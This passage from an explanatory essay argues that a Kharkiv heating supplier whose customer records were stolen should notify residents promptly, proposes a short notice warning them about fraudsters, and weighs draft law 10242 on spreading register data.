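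This is a good reason to delay a notice for days, while specialists cut off the intruder, but not for months. The intruder's hidden access becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, so the company has to remove it quickly whether or not it plans to tell anyone. After that, it has little reason left to stay silent. If the heating supplier had still told its customers nothing by 6 December, two months after SOCRadar's report, it would need a specific reason, such as a request from investigators.

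Secrecy also has support in parliament. Draft law 10242 would punish spreading data from public electronic registers in wartime with two to five years in prison, according to Закон і Бізнес's *За поширення даних з реєстрів хочуть давати до 5 років* (2026). On 26 October, parliamentary leaders asked for the bill to be reconsidered urgently. Media groups object that it could cover journalists' reports, and that a case could be used to identify a source even if it never reached a verdict.

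The bill concerns state registers, so it should not apply to a heating company's customer file. A similar rule for utilities would do little to stop a thief who is already breaking several laws, and it could put at risk the outsiders who sometimes expose a theft by checking a sample of the data.

A compromise is easier because residents and attackers want different information. The company can tell the public what the thief took and how a fraudster might use it, which is what residents need to know. An attacker would want to know which flaw let CyberXero in, what software the company runs and whether the flaw is still open, so the company can give those details only to CERT-UA. CERT-UA can then privately warn other heating companies that use the same billing software.

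Warnings of this kind already reach people in Kharkiv. In September 2026, Харків Новини Онлайн's *Шахраї розсилають електронні листи та повідомлення в месенджерах із фальшивими рахунками* described fake electricity bills that seemed to come from the Ministry of Energy and linked to a site that collected personal and bank details. Readers could protect themselves without learning anything about a power company's security.

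If the heating supplier confirmed SOCRadar's account, its notice could be as short as this:

> An intruder has copied customer records from our company, including names, home addresses and personal account numbers. Someone who knows your account number may not work for us. Our staff will never ask for your card details or a code from your bank. You do not need to call us, follow a link or do anything else to keep your heating on.

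The last sentence is there partly to protect the phone lines. Харків Новини Онлайн's *Не чекай на лінії* (2026) reports that the city's 1562 line for utility problems is often overloaded when the heating season starts, and directs residents to an app. If even one in twenty of the households in the stolen file called about the notice, operators would get about 28,000 extra calls, and people with burst pipes would have to wait longer.

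The sentence also makes the notice harder for fraudsters to exploit. They could copy the notice and add a link or phone number, but residents who had read the original would know the company had not asked them to use either.

The company could print the notice on its next monthly bill, which would reach pensioners who never use its website. Families who have left Kharkiv may not see a paper bill, so the notice should also appear in their online accounts and on the bank pages where they pay for heating, if the banks agree. Former customers are the hardest to reach. Their addresses may be out of date, but their names are still in the file, and some may have left an email address or phone number when they closed their accounts.
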